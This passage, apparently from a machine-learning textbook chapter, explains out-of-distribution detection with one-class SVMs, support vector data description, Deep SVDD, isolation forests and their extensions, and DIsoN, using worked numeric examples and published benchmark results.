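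To solve the problem, one attaches a weight α_i ≥ 0 to each of the first constraints and sets the derivatives with respect to w, ρ and ξ_i to zero. The derivatives give three conditions:

w = Σ_i α_i Φ(x_i), Σ_i α_i = 1, and 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1/(νn)

Substituting them back leaves a problem in the weights alone, the dual:

minimise ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j)

subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ_i α_i = 1

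*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) notes that the dual of a one-class SVM closely resembles that of a two-class SVM. The main difference is that the one-class dual lacks the condition Σ_i α_i y_i = 0, where y_i is the label +1 or −1. That condition can't hold if every label is +1.

A new input x is familiar if f(x) = +1, where

f(x) = sgn(Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ)

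The kernel sum is a familiarity score, and its negative is the unfamiliarity score. Any training point whose weight is strictly between the two limits lies on the plane, so its kernel sum equals ρ.

### The parameter ν

The training points with non-zero weight are called support vectors, and only they affect the score. Schölkopf and colleagues' parameter ν limits both their number and the number of training outliers, the points that end up on the wrong side of the plane. As *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) states the rule,

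share of outliers ≤ ν ≤ share of support vectors

Both bounds follow from the conditions on the weights. Every outlier has positive slack, and a point with positive slack must have the maximum weight, 1/(νn). The weights sum to 1, so at most νn points can have the maximum weight. No point can exceed it, so at least νn points must have positive weight, which makes them support vectors. With 1,000 training fish and ν = 0.05, no weight exceeds 0.02, so there are at most 50 outliers and at least 50 support vectors. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) adds that the fractions of outliers and support vectors become equal as the training set grows, provided that the distribution has no discrete components.

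A user who wants a region containing about 95% of familiar inputs can therefore start with ν = 0.05. But ν bounds the fraction of points outside the region only for the training data, so a threshold set from held-out familiar inputs controls the false-alarm rate more reliably than ρ does.

### The smallest enclosing sphere

Tax and Duin's method, support vector data description (SVDD), encloses the mapped data in a small sphere with centre c and radius R:

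minimise R² + C Σ_i ξ_i

subject to ‖Φ(x_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i

The dual of support vector data description maximises Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x_i) − Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j), where the weights α_i sum to 1 and each is at most C. If k(x, x) is the same for every input, the first term is constant and the problem becomes the one-class SVM's dual with C = 1/(νn). *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* states the condition as a kernel that depends only on x − y, such as the Gaussian. The mapped data then lie on the unit sphere, where a plane and a second sphere can cut off the same cap.

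With other kernels the two methods can differ greatly. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, training points at 9, 10 and 11, and no slack, the one-class SVM accepts everything from 9 upwards, including the fish at 40, while SVDD accepts only the interval from 9 to 11. The one-class SVM gets its closed boundary from the Gaussian kernel.

### A worked example with three points

Take the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two inputs, with training points 0, 1 and 2, and ν = 1. No weight can exceed 1/3 and the weights must sum to 1, so each equals 1/3. The familiarity score is the average of three kernels:

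s(x) = [exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²) + exp(−(x − 2)²)] / 3

| x | s(x) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 30 | about 10⁻³⁴¹ |

The area under each bump is √π, so dividing s(x) by √π gives a kernel density estimate, a standard measure of how densely data lie around a point. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* notes this link for ν = 1. With a smaller ν, the score is a weighted version of the estimate. Many of the weights may be zero, which reduces the computation needed to score new inputs.

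In the example, lowering ν to 0.5 raises the cap on each weight to 0.67. The weights become 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, ρ is 0.48, and the accepted region is the interval from 0 to 2. Weight moves from the middle to the edges because the dual penalises giving weight to points that resemble each other. With ν = 1, any ρ of 0.58 or more solves the problem. Using such a ρ as the threshold would reject most or all of the training data, so the user has to choose a threshold separately. A threshold of 0.1 would accept inputs between about −1.1 and 3.1.

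The accepted region is bounded for any positive threshold because every kernel falls to zero with distance. A one-class SVM therefore rejects inputs far from the training data, which softmax accepts with near certainty.

The same property makes all very distant points score alike. The scores at 5 and 10 differ by only 0.00004, and at x = 30 the true value is too small for double-precision arithmetic, so the computer stores zero, as it does at x = 1,000. These points still raise an alarm, but an inspector can't use the scores to find the most extreme one. Taking the logarithm before rounding makes it possible to rank them. At x = 10, −log s(x) is about 65, of which 64 is the squared distance to the nearest training point.

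### One boundary or one per class

When there are several familiar classes, a single boundary can be fitted around all the data, and whatever falls inside it passed to an ordinary classifier. In *Open-Set Classification for Automated Genre Identification*, Pritsos and Stamatatos (2013) instead sorted web pages into genres such as blogs, news and e-shops by fitting a one-class SVM for each genre. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) describe this method's decision rule in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*. A page is unknown if every SVM rejects it, and if several accept it, it gets the label of the most confident one.

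Fitting a separate boundary to each class keeps small classes from being left out entirely. Suppose a boat's training set has 1,000 fish, of which only 30 are pollock. With a single boundary and ν = 0.05, up to 50 fish can be outliers, and all 30 pollock could be among them. A separate SVM for pollock with the same ν can leave out at most one. Each class can also have its own kernel width, which helps if cod vary more than haddock.

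The disadvantage is that each SVM learns nothing from the other classes. In *Open-set recognition for different classifiers*, Mendes Júnior (2018) argues that this makes it hard to draw a boundary that is neither too tight nor too loose. As a partial remedy, he proposes using the other known classes to choose ν and the kernel width. Settings that make the cod SVM accept many haddock then do badly in validation, even though the SVM trains only on cod.

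Pritsos (2020), in *Open-set web genre identification*, found one-class SVMs generally uncompetitive on web pages, but they did beat an ensemble method called RFSE when very few genres were known and the unknown pages were varied. Training on a single class should be the smallest disadvantage in that setting, because there are few other known classes to learn from.

### When an ordinary SVM has a bounded region

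An ordinary two-class SVM can also use a Gaussian kernel. Its decision function is

f(x) = sgn(Σ_i y_i α_i k(x_i, x) + b)

where y_i is +1 for the class of interest and −1 for everything else, and b is a constant that training determines. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that the region this SVM assigns to the positive class is bounded if and only if b is negative. Far from every support vector the kernels vanish and only b remains. If b is negative, every sufficiently distant point gets a negative label. If b is positive, every sufficiently distant point gets a positive one, and the class has infinite open space. For SVMs without a constant term, the sum approaches zero from above or below depending on the training data, so there is no general guarantee.

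A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel satisfies the condition that b be negative, because −ρ takes the place of b and ρ is positive. An ordinary SVM can have a positive b. In a two-dimensional example with two compact classes and a third that formed a ring around them, b was −0.83 and −0.86 for the compact classes but +0.59 for the ring, so the ring's SVM accepted all points outside the ring, however far away.

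On 22 datasets, Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that b was negative in 98.5% of cases on average when each SVM separated one class from all the others, but in only 50.3% when each separated a single pair of classes. Their informal explanation is that the many examples of other classes tend to surround the class of interest.

The 98.5% is less reassuring for a system with many classes, because one unbounded SVM makes the accepted region unbounded. If failures were independent, a system of 12 SVMs would include at least one unbounded SVM about 17% of the time. Mendes Júnior and colleagues therefore add a term λb to the training objective and discard settings that leave b at zero or above. Their method came first on most measures in a comparison that included per-class one-class SVMs, but two methods based on extreme-value statistics came close, and one of them doesn't guarantee a bounded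 region. The guarantee is useful against extreme inputs, but it doesn't explain most of the differences in accuracy.

SVMs trained on pairs of classes need a different safeguard. Software usually combines their outputs into class probabilities and rejects inputs whose top probability is low. Mendes Júnior shows that, with a Gaussian kernel, the top probability approaches a fixed value far from the data, which was 0.876 in one example with three classes. With any rejection threshold below that value, the system accepts an infinite region. Some ambiguous inputs near the training data get a lower probability, so the system rejects them first.

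### Kernel width

A bounded region can still be far too small or too large, and its size depends mainly on γ. Suppose the kernel in the three-point example is narrowed to exp(−100d²) and ν is 0.5. The training points now have almost no similarity to one another, so each has a weight of 1/3, scores 1/3 and lies exactly on the boundary. None of them is an outlier, which is allowed because ν is only an upper bound on the fraction of training outliers. But a new input at 0.5, halfway between two training points, scores about 10⁻¹¹ and is flagged as an anomaly. The SVM has memorised the training data and would reject almost every new familiar input.

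If the kernel is too wide, the detector gives high scores to inputs in the gaps between groups of training data. For example, suppose the data form two tight groups of equal weight, one around 0 and the other around 10. With the kernel exp(−d²/9), the score is 0.50 at either group and 0.06 at the midpoint. With the wider kernel exp(−d²/100), it is 0.68 at the groups and 0.78 at the midpoint, so an input unlike either group scores as more familiar than the training data.

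For very small γ the kernel is approximately 1 − γ‖x − x_i‖², and the score becomes

s(x) ≈ constant − γ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the weighted average of the training points. The accepted region is then a ball around a single centre, whatever the shape of the data. A ring-shaped class would have its most familiar point in the empty middle.

If the kernel is too narrow, the SVM flags many held-out familiar inputs as anomalies, which makes the error easy to detect. A kernel that is too wide passes the same test, because a region that covers the gaps between familiar inputs also accepts the inputs themselves. Detecting that error requires inputs from outside the class, so Mendes Júnior's use of other known classes helps. However, OOD inputs that turn up later may lie in different places from those classes.

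### Many dimensions and irrelevant features

As the number of features grows, the distances between inputs vary less relative to their average. If each familiar input has D independent features that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two of these inputs averages 2D, with a standard deviation of √(8D). With 1,000 features, the average is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 89, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. The kernel exp(−γd²) with γ = 1 is then roughly e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for each pair, which a computer stores as zero. As a result, every new input gets the same score, whether familiar or not. A common fix is to make γ inversely proportional to the number of features.

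A wider kernel avoids the zeros, but irrelevant features can still hide a difference. With a very wide kernel, the score depends on the squared distance from the centre. For familiar inputs with D features, this distance averages D with a standard deviation of √(2D). A fish that lies five standard deviations from the average on one feature and is typical on the rest has a squared distance about 24 higher than usual. With 10 features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 4.5, so the fish stands out. With 1,000 features, it is about 45, and the AUROC for such fish is only about 0.65.

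Having many features isn't always harmful. If the unfamiliar fish differs by half a standard deviation on each of the 1,000 features, its squared distance is about 250 higher, more than five times the normal variation. The detector fails when the difference affects only a few features and the rest add noise. Real features are also often correlated, so thousands of pixels may behave like far fewer independent measurements.

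Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of features by keeping only the directions in which the training data vary most. Mendes Júnior and colleagues used it to cut their ImageNet features from 1,024 to 100. PCA can remove noise, but also the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. An unfamiliar input that differs only along a discarded direction will land among the familiar data, no matter how large the difference, so the accepted region is no longer bounded in the original space.

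### Contaminated data and new classes

If some mackerel end up in the training set unnoticed, the SVM treats them as familiar. A positive ν allows the SVM to exclude such points but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, suppose the training set contains the points 0, 1 and 2 and a stray point at 10. Setting ν = 0.5 allows up to two outliers, but the solution excludes none of the points. The stray point has a weight of 0.33, lies exactly on the boundary and makes the detector accept another input at 10. It becomes an outlier only when ν exceeds about 0.77.

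Larger samples make isolated errors easier to exclude. With 1,000 points and ν = 0.05, a stray point has a weight of at most 0.02, too little to reach the boundary if the familiar data set it at, say, 0.3. But the weights of similar errors add up, so thirty nearly identical photographs of mackerel could reach a combined score of 0.6 and form a separate accepted region. Raising ν helps only up to a point, because the errors aren't labeled and the SVM may exclude rare familiar fish instead.

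Changing ν doesn't solve the problem of new classes that fall inside the boundary, such as mackerel that measure 5 on the body-shape index. To detect them, the designer has to add a feature that separates the species.

One alternative to the one-class SVM is to scatter artificial points uniformly over the input space and train an ordinary SVM to separate the real data from them. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* describes an experiment from 2006 in which this approach significantly outperformed the one-class SVM. Training penalizes a large accepted region because it contains many artificial points. In a high-dimensional space, however, a practical number of artificial points covers very little of the volume.

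### Training cost and approximate kernels

The dual problem involves a kernel value for every pair of training points. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, there are 2.5 billion values, which take up about 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Schölkopf and colleagues solve it by adjusting two weights at a time, so a program doesn't need to hold all the values in memory, but it still has to compute many of them. Scoring also becomes slower as the training set grows, because each new input requires a kernel evaluation for every support vector, and there are at least νn support vectors. With ν = 0.05 and 50,000 images, that is at least 2,500 evaluations per input.

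Random features can replace the exact kernel with a cheaper approximation. The method relies on the identity

exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) = average of cos(⟨ω, x − y⟩)

where the average runs over random vectors ω whose components follow a bell curve with variance 2γ. With 1,000 random vectors, a program can represent each image by 2,000 sines and cosines and train a linear one-class SVM on them. The 50,000 images then require 100 million numbers instead of 2.5 billion, and the time to score an input no longer depends on the number of support vectors. Stochastic training can reduce memory use further by processing the images in small batches.

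The approximation weakens the guarantee far from the data. With 1,000 random vectors, the error for a distant pair is typically about 0.02, far more than the true score of 0.00004 at x = 5 in the worked example. The approximate score also never settles at zero, because sines and cosines repeat. In principle, it returns close to the values it takes on familiar inputs at some very distant points, so the accepted region is no longer bounded. Such points are extremely rare with 1,000 random vectors, but they matter to a designer who chose the method for its closed boundary.

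### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ that learns to place the familiar data inside a small sphere. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, give its objective as

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

The first term shrinks the sphere, the second penalises training points outside it, and the third keeps the weights W_l of each layer small. The unfamiliarity score is

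s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²

and a positive value raises an alarm. The network reduces an image to far fewer numbers than its pixels, so Deep SVDD needs no table of kernel values, and scoring takes one pass through the network. It may also learn to suppress features that vary a great deal among familiar inputs.

The same freedom allows a useless solution called hypersphere collapse. The network can set the weights of its last layer to zero and output the constant c for every input. The radius and the penalty for outside points are then both zero, and the zero weights also keep the third term low. Training appears to have succeeded, but every input gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The objective does not reward the network for keeping information about unfamiliar inputs.

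Yang, Huang and colleagues also criticise how Deep SVDD usually sets the sphere. The centre is the average output of the untrained network, and the radius is based on a quantile of the distances, so training doesn't optimise them jointly with the network. Some earlier remedies for collapse require the network to reconstruct its input, while others generate artificial anomalies near the familiar data.

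In their own method, Yang, Huang and colleagues add a few labelled anomalies and penalise any that fall inside a second, larger sphere with the same centre. The network is then penalised for sending every input to the centre, because the anomalies end up there too. The method also learns the centre and radius as part of the network's last layer. They report better detection than several recent methods on images and tables, but their method needs labelled anomalies, which a one-class SVM doesn't. If those anomalies are all scratched bottles, the network may learn little about cracked ones.

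Deep SVDD's sphere is bounded in the network's output space, but the set of inputs that map into it may not be. If the first layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, some changes to the pixels leave the layer's output the same, however large they are. An input can therefore be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still map to the centre of the sphere.

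## Isolation forests

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the training data at random until each point is alone, which avoids the one-class SVM's slow comparisons with stored training points. A fish with an unusual body shape should be alone after a few splits, while an ordinary cod has many similar neighbours and needs more. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced the method, which treats points that need fewer splits as more unfamiliar.

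### Building the trees

To build one tree, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training data.
2. Choose one feature at random.
3. Choose a random split value between the lowest and highest values of that feature among the points at hand.
4. Send the points below the split to the left branch and the others to the right.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each branch until a point is alone, the remaining points are identical or the tree reaches a height limit.

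The forest has many such trees, each with its own subsample. *IsolationForest* in the machine-learning toolkit Weka uses 100 trees and subsamples of 256 points by default. Training therefore processes 25,600 points in total, whether the boat has 1,000 photographs or a million. The usual height limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, which is 8 for 256 points, so scoring an input takes at most 800 comparisons of single numbers across the 100 trees.

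Small subsamples also reduce the harm from contaminated training data. Suppose a training set of 1,000 fish includes 30 nearly identical mackerel by mistake. A subsample of 256 contains about eight of them. If one split separates those eight from the other fish, isolating each one takes about 3.4 more splits, so their paths are still short. A one-class SVM could accept the same group as familiar.

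### From path length to score

The path length h(x) is the number of splits an input x passes through on its way down a tree. If the height limit stops the tree early, the final branch may still hold m training points. The online chapter *Isolation Forests* gives the usual correction:

h(x) = e + c(m)

Here e is the number of splits passed and c(m) estimates how many more would isolate one of m points. The same function turns the average path over all trees, E[h(x)], into a score:

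s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

where n is the subsample size and H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is approximately ln i + 0.577. The formula for c(n) gives the average path if each split is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between neighbouring values. An input with exactly that average path scores 0.5, and shorter paths give scores closer to 1. With 256 points, c is about 10.2, so an average path of 5 scores about 0.71 and one of 12 about 0.44.

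Real splits are more likely to fall into wide gaps, and this is why the method works. Take four training points with a single feature, at 0, 1, 2 and 10. The first split is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, so it isolates the point at 10 with a probability of 0.8. Working through all the possible splits gives these averages, with c(4) = 2.17:

| Point | Average path | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
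| 0 | 2.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.68 |

### Inputs beyond the training range

The body-shape index of the training fish runs from −6 to 16. Every split lies inside that range, so a fish with an index of 16 and one with an index of 40 fall on the same side of every split. They get the same score, although the second is much more unusual.

Whether the forest flags the fish at 40 therefore depends on how it scores the edge of the training data. If each split is equally likely to fall into any gap and the trees have no height limit, a point at the edge of 256 values has an average path length of H(255), or about 6.1, and a score of 0.66. A threshold of 0.6 flags the fish at 16 and everything beyond it. A threshold of 0.7 accepts both fish and every higher value, so the accepted region is infinite, unlike that of a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

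Adding features doesn't remove this limit. A forest has finitely many splits, so an input that moves away in a straight line eventually crosses the last split in its path, and its score is constant from then on. The score therefore can't separate a mildly unusual input from an extreme one, though it doesn't become steadily more misleading with distance, as softmax confidence does in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

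Distance matters more for an outlier that is already in the training set, because a more distant outlier widens the range from which the algorithm draws splits. If the point at 10 in the example moves to 100 before training, the first split isolates it with a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.8, and its score rises from 0.68 to 0.72. The score can't exceed 0.73, because isolating a point takes at least one split. Pelletier (2024) proves in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method effectively detects geometrically isolated points within a finite sample. That result doesn't cover the fish at 40, which isn't in the sample. Liu and colleagues report that the forest also works when the training set contains no anomalies, which is plausible if later anomalies lie at or beyond the edge of the training data on several features.

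### False familiarity between clusters

Each split uses one feature, so it cuts the space parallel to an axis, which distorts the scores. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) shows this with maps of the score over two-dimensional data. For a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0), bands of low scores extend from the cloud along both axes, although the score should depend only on distance from the centre. A point near (4, 0) passes through many more splits than one near (3, 3), even though the two are about equally far out.

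With two clusters, the bands cross and create what Hariri and colleagues call ghost clusters. If one cluster lies around (0, 10) and the other around (10, 0), the forest gives low scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there are no data.

The path of the point (0, 0) through a tree shows why. The first split almost always separates the two clusters. If it cuts the horizontal feature, the point goes to the same side as the cluster at (0, 10). Its horizontal value is ordinary for that cluster, and only its vertical value is extreme. If the first split cuts the vertical feature, the point joins the other cluster and the roles of the features are reversed. Either way, about half of the later splits treat the point as a normal member of the cluster.

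The point (5, 5) lies halfway between the clusters. Whichever cluster it is grouped with, both of its values are extreme, so the tree isolates it sooner than (0, 0). The forest therefore ranks (5, 5) as more unfamiliar, even though it is 7.1 units from the nearest cluster centre and (0, 0) is 10 units away. For the fish classifier, this means an unknown species with the length of a cod and the colour of a haddock may pass unnoticed.

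Curved data cause a similar problem. When Hariri and colleagues fitted a forest to points along a wave, the forest treated the data as roughly one large rectangle, so an anomaly between two crests would score as normal.

### Irrelevant features

Choosing features at random weakens the score when only a few features are unusual. Suppose an input lies beyond the training range on one feature and is ordinary on the others. A split on the unusual feature leaves the input on the outer side with, on average, half of the remaining points, while a split on an ordinary feature tends to leave it on the more crowded side, with an average of two thirds of them. Isolating the input therefore takes more splits as the share of ordinary features rises.

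For subsamples of 256, independent features, splits equally likely to fall into any gap and no height limit, the averages are approximately:

| Number of features, one of them extreme | Average path | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 0.50 |

With 100 features, the extreme value shortens the average path by about 0.07 splits. The path of an ordinary input varies by about 2.8 splits from tree to tree, so an average over 100 trees has a random error of about 0.28 splits, four times the size of the shortening. More trees would reduce this error, but natural differences between familiar inputs would remain.

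This seems to conflict with the claim by Liu and colleagues that the forest works well with many irrelevant features. Both can be true if the anomalies are extreme on enough of the other features, because the effect depends on the share of features that are extreme. An input that is extreme on 50 of 100 features has the same expected path as one that is extreme on one of two. The designer can also select features before training, for example by keeping only those with heavy tails. That works best if the training set already contains some anomalies, since a feature's tails in clean data are little help in predicting where new classes will differ.

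*PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder) changes the score instead. It treats a point as an anomaly if a few attribute values are enough to distinguish it from most other points, and it scores an input by how sparse the data are in the emptiest box that contains it. An extreme value on one of 100 features can then produce a high score even if the other 99 are ordinary.

Another solution is to give the forest very few features. Moradi, Grasso and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, reduce each photograph of a 3D-printed part to two numbers. A neural network estimates the noise in the image, and the two numbers summarise the edges in that estimate, one over the whole image and the other in its most irregular area. A forest of 100 trees trained on 81 normal photographs caught 93% of defective parts, and 77% of its alarms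 were correct. Moradi and colleagues still had to set the contamination level, the assumed share of outliers in the training data, which determines the threshold, and they used 0.05.

### Sloped splits and deep forests

Hariri and colleagues tried two ways to remove the false bands. The simpler one rotates each subsample by a random angle before building its tree. Each tree still produces bands, but they point in different directions and largely average out. Before a tree scores a new input, the input must be rotated the same way as that tree's subsample. In many dimensions, there is also no obvious way to choose the rotations.

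They prefer the extended isolation forest, which draws a new direction for every split. At each branch, it chooses a random direction w and a random point p within the range of the data, and sends an input x to the left if

(x − p) · w ≤ 0

A standard forest is the special case in which w always points along a single axis. Sloped splits can expose the ghost cluster at (0, 0). Along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the two real clusters project to the same place and (0, 0) projects far from them, so a single split can separate the ghost cluster from both. Hariri and colleagues found that sloped splits made the scores much more even around the round cloud without appreciably increasing computing time.

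Sloped splits don't solve the other two problems. The extended forest still has finitely many splits, so its score stops changing far from the data. Irrelevant features still weaken the signal, because each direction mixes all the features. With 100 features of equal spread, an input that lies five standard deviations out on one of them typically moves only about half a standard deviation along a random direction. The extended forest's scores also depend on the units of measurement. A standard forest gives the same scores whether the crew records length in millimetres or metres, but in an extended forest a feature with large numbers can dominate every split.

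*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) makes the split directions adjustable. If the splits in a two-dimensional plot run mostly parallel to the horizontal axis, the forest becomes more sensitive to unusual vertical values. This can counter dilution, but only if the designer knows in advance which features will matter.

Changing the score can also help. *Isolation forests* (2021) used extended forests to compare path length with several scores based on point density on six tabular datasets. Replacing path length with a median-density score raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85 on one dataset and from 0.61 to 0.70 on another, but made little difference or slightly reduced it on the other four.

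In *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) keep the splits parallel to the axes but transform the data first. They pass the data through several neural networks with random, untrained weights and build trees on the outputs. A straight split in the new space can correspond to a curved one in the original, so the trees can isolate an anomaly that lies between the crests of wave-shaped data. The networks don't learn which features matter, so success depends on some of them happening to separate the anomaly.

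### A forest on softmax vectors

An isolation forest can also use a classifier's output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) fitted a forest to the softmax vectors of a validation set of familiar images, using each class probability as a feature. The method requires no change to the classifier, and it can in principle find unusual probability patterns that MSP ignores.

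They trained classifiers on five datasets: cats and dogs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, diseased and healthy cassava leaves (Cassava), and car models (Cars196). All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For each classifier, the unfamiliar images came from six OOD datasets: the other four, plus textures and house numbers. The table gives averages over these six.

| Training data | Classes | Classification error | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, forest | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, forest |
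| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Cassava | 5 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Cars196 | 196 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Average | | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The forest and MSP tie on average AUROC but differ widely on individual datasets. The forest does worse than MSP against all six OOD datasets on CIFAR-100 and better against all six on Cars196. The number of classes alone can't explain this, since Cars196 has nearly twice as many. The forest's AUROC is lower on both than on the three datasets with ten classes or fewer, as dilution would predict, but MSP does far worse on Cars196 than on CIFAR-100. The Cars196 classifier mislabels a third of its familiar images, and 5% of them have a top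 probability below 0.08, so low confidence is poor evidence that an image is unfamiliar. The other probabilities may still contain a useful pattern.

The forest's lead on CIFAR-10 is less meaningful than it appears. CIFAR-10 has classes for cats, dogs and cars, so two of the six "unfamiliar" datasets contain kinds of objects the classifier was trained on. The forest's largest gain is on the cars, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.70. Without those two datasets, the average AUROC is 0.96 for the forest and 0.95 for MSP.

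### Why equal AUROCs gave unequal errors

Diers and Pigorsch put most weight on a third measure, the error at a fixed threshold. On Cassava, the forest had an error of 0.22 and MSP had an error of 0.57, although their AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.85. The errors can differ this much because error, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold and on how many images of each kind the test contains.

Diers and Pigorsch describe the error as the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts, but their detailed figures fit only if the error also counts familiar images that the detector flags. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, the Cassava test has 1,885 familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP flags about 94 of them and accepts about 7,600 unfamiliar ones. That makes roughly 7,700 mistakes in 11,885 images, an error of 0.65. A detector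 that flagged every image would make only 1,885 mistakes, an error of 0.16.

On Cassava, flagging every image would give an average error of 0.20 across the six OOD datasets, slightly better than the forest's 0.22. The forest's error is therefore low because its threshold flags many images and most of the test images are unfamiliar. If its threshold had also accepted 95% of familiar images, its average error would have been about 0.62, judging by its published FPR95 values, which is higher than MSP's 0.57.

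On CIFAR-100 and Cars196, by contrast, the forest's errors are exactly those of a detector that accepts every image. Diers and Pigorsch don't state the forest's threshold, but they used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which flag scores above 0.5.

A rough calculation shows why no image might score above 0.5. A subsample of 256 CIFAR-100 images contains two or three from each class, so a split on one class's probability usually separates only those two or three from the rest. After eight splits, a typical image still shares its branch with more than 200 others, so its corrected path is about 18 and its score about 0.3. A threshold set from held-out familiar images would have avoided this problem, because it doesn't assume that ordinary inputs score near 0.5.

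Diers and Pigorsch also trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to separate the softmax vectors of familiar inputs from those of food photographs. It had an average AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 0.25. The classifier was trained on examples of outliers and the forest and MSP weren't, so their results aren't directly comparable. Most of the classifier's advantage in AUROC came from Cars196, where it reached 0.99.

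### DIsoN

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) replaces random splits with a trained network. For each input, it trains a new network to separate that input from the training data, and it uses the number of training steps as the familiarity score. Fewer steps mean a less familiar input. The network can learn which differences matter, so the method doesn't depend on a random split happening to use the right feature.

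The network starts with the existing classifier's feature layers and a new output that estimates the probability that an image is the one under test. Each training batch contains many copies of the test image, because otherwise the network could be almost perfectly accurate by labelling every image as training data. Training stops when the network has classified the test image correctly in five consecutive updates and correctly labels at least 85% of the training images.

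A network can memorise almost any single image, so familiar and unfamiliar images can take equally few steps. Wagner and colleagues therefore randomly crop, rotate or otherwise vary the images during training. On skin photographs, this raised the AUROC by about 0.14.

The method is designed for hospitals that can't obtain a company's training data. The company trains a copy of the network on its own images while the hospital trains another on the new scan. After each round, they average the two sets of weights, giving the company's version 0.8 of the total weight. The score is the number of rounds. If each side takes one step per round and the averaging weights match each side's share of a combined batch, the result is identical to training in one place. In practice, each side takes several steps per round, which reduces communication but makes the match approximate.

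The full version compares a scan only with training images of its predicted class. The table gives its AUROCs alongside those of a deep isolation forest, MSP and CIDER, which trains the classifier to form compact, well-separated classes.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | MSP | Deep isolation forest | CIDER | DIsoN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays; the same with pacemakers | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
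| Skin photographs; the same with rulers | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Breast ultrasound; the same with text labels | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tissue from one source; seven near-OOD sets | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Tissue from one source; two far-OOD sets | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

DIsoN has the highest figure in every row, though PALM, another method that changes the classifier's training, reached 0.99 on the far-OOD tissue. The ultrasound result is uncertain because the test had only 56 familiar images. In the first three rows, the unfamiliar images have an added object rather than a new disease, so these results provide little evidence of how well the methods detect new classes.

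The deep isolation forest was close to chance in the first three rows and well below it on tissue, where it usually ranked the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Weak features may be the reason. Vaze and colleagues found that images of new classes tend to produce short feature vectors. If the training values also crowd together near zero, a forest needs many splits to isolate such an image.

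DIsoN's main drawback is that it is slow, taking about 40 seconds to 4 minutes per image. The company must also keep its training data available and take part in every check. That may be acceptable for a hospital scan, but not for a camera above a conveyor belt of fish.

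## Open-set nearest neighbours and neighbour distance

An isolation forest's score stops changing far from the training data, but the distance from an input to its nearest training example keeps growing. A detector can therefore flag inputs whose distance exceeds a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the units and on how spread out each class is. *Nearest Neighbors Distance Ratio Open-Set Classifier* (Mendes Júnior, de Souza and colleagues, 2017) introduced the open-set nearest neighbour rule (OSNN), which avoids a fixed distance threshold by using the ratio of two distances.

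### The distance ratio

To score an input x, OSNN finds the nearest training example u₁, then the nearest training example u₂ that belongs to a different class, and computes

r(x) = ‖x − u₁‖ / ‖x − u₂‖

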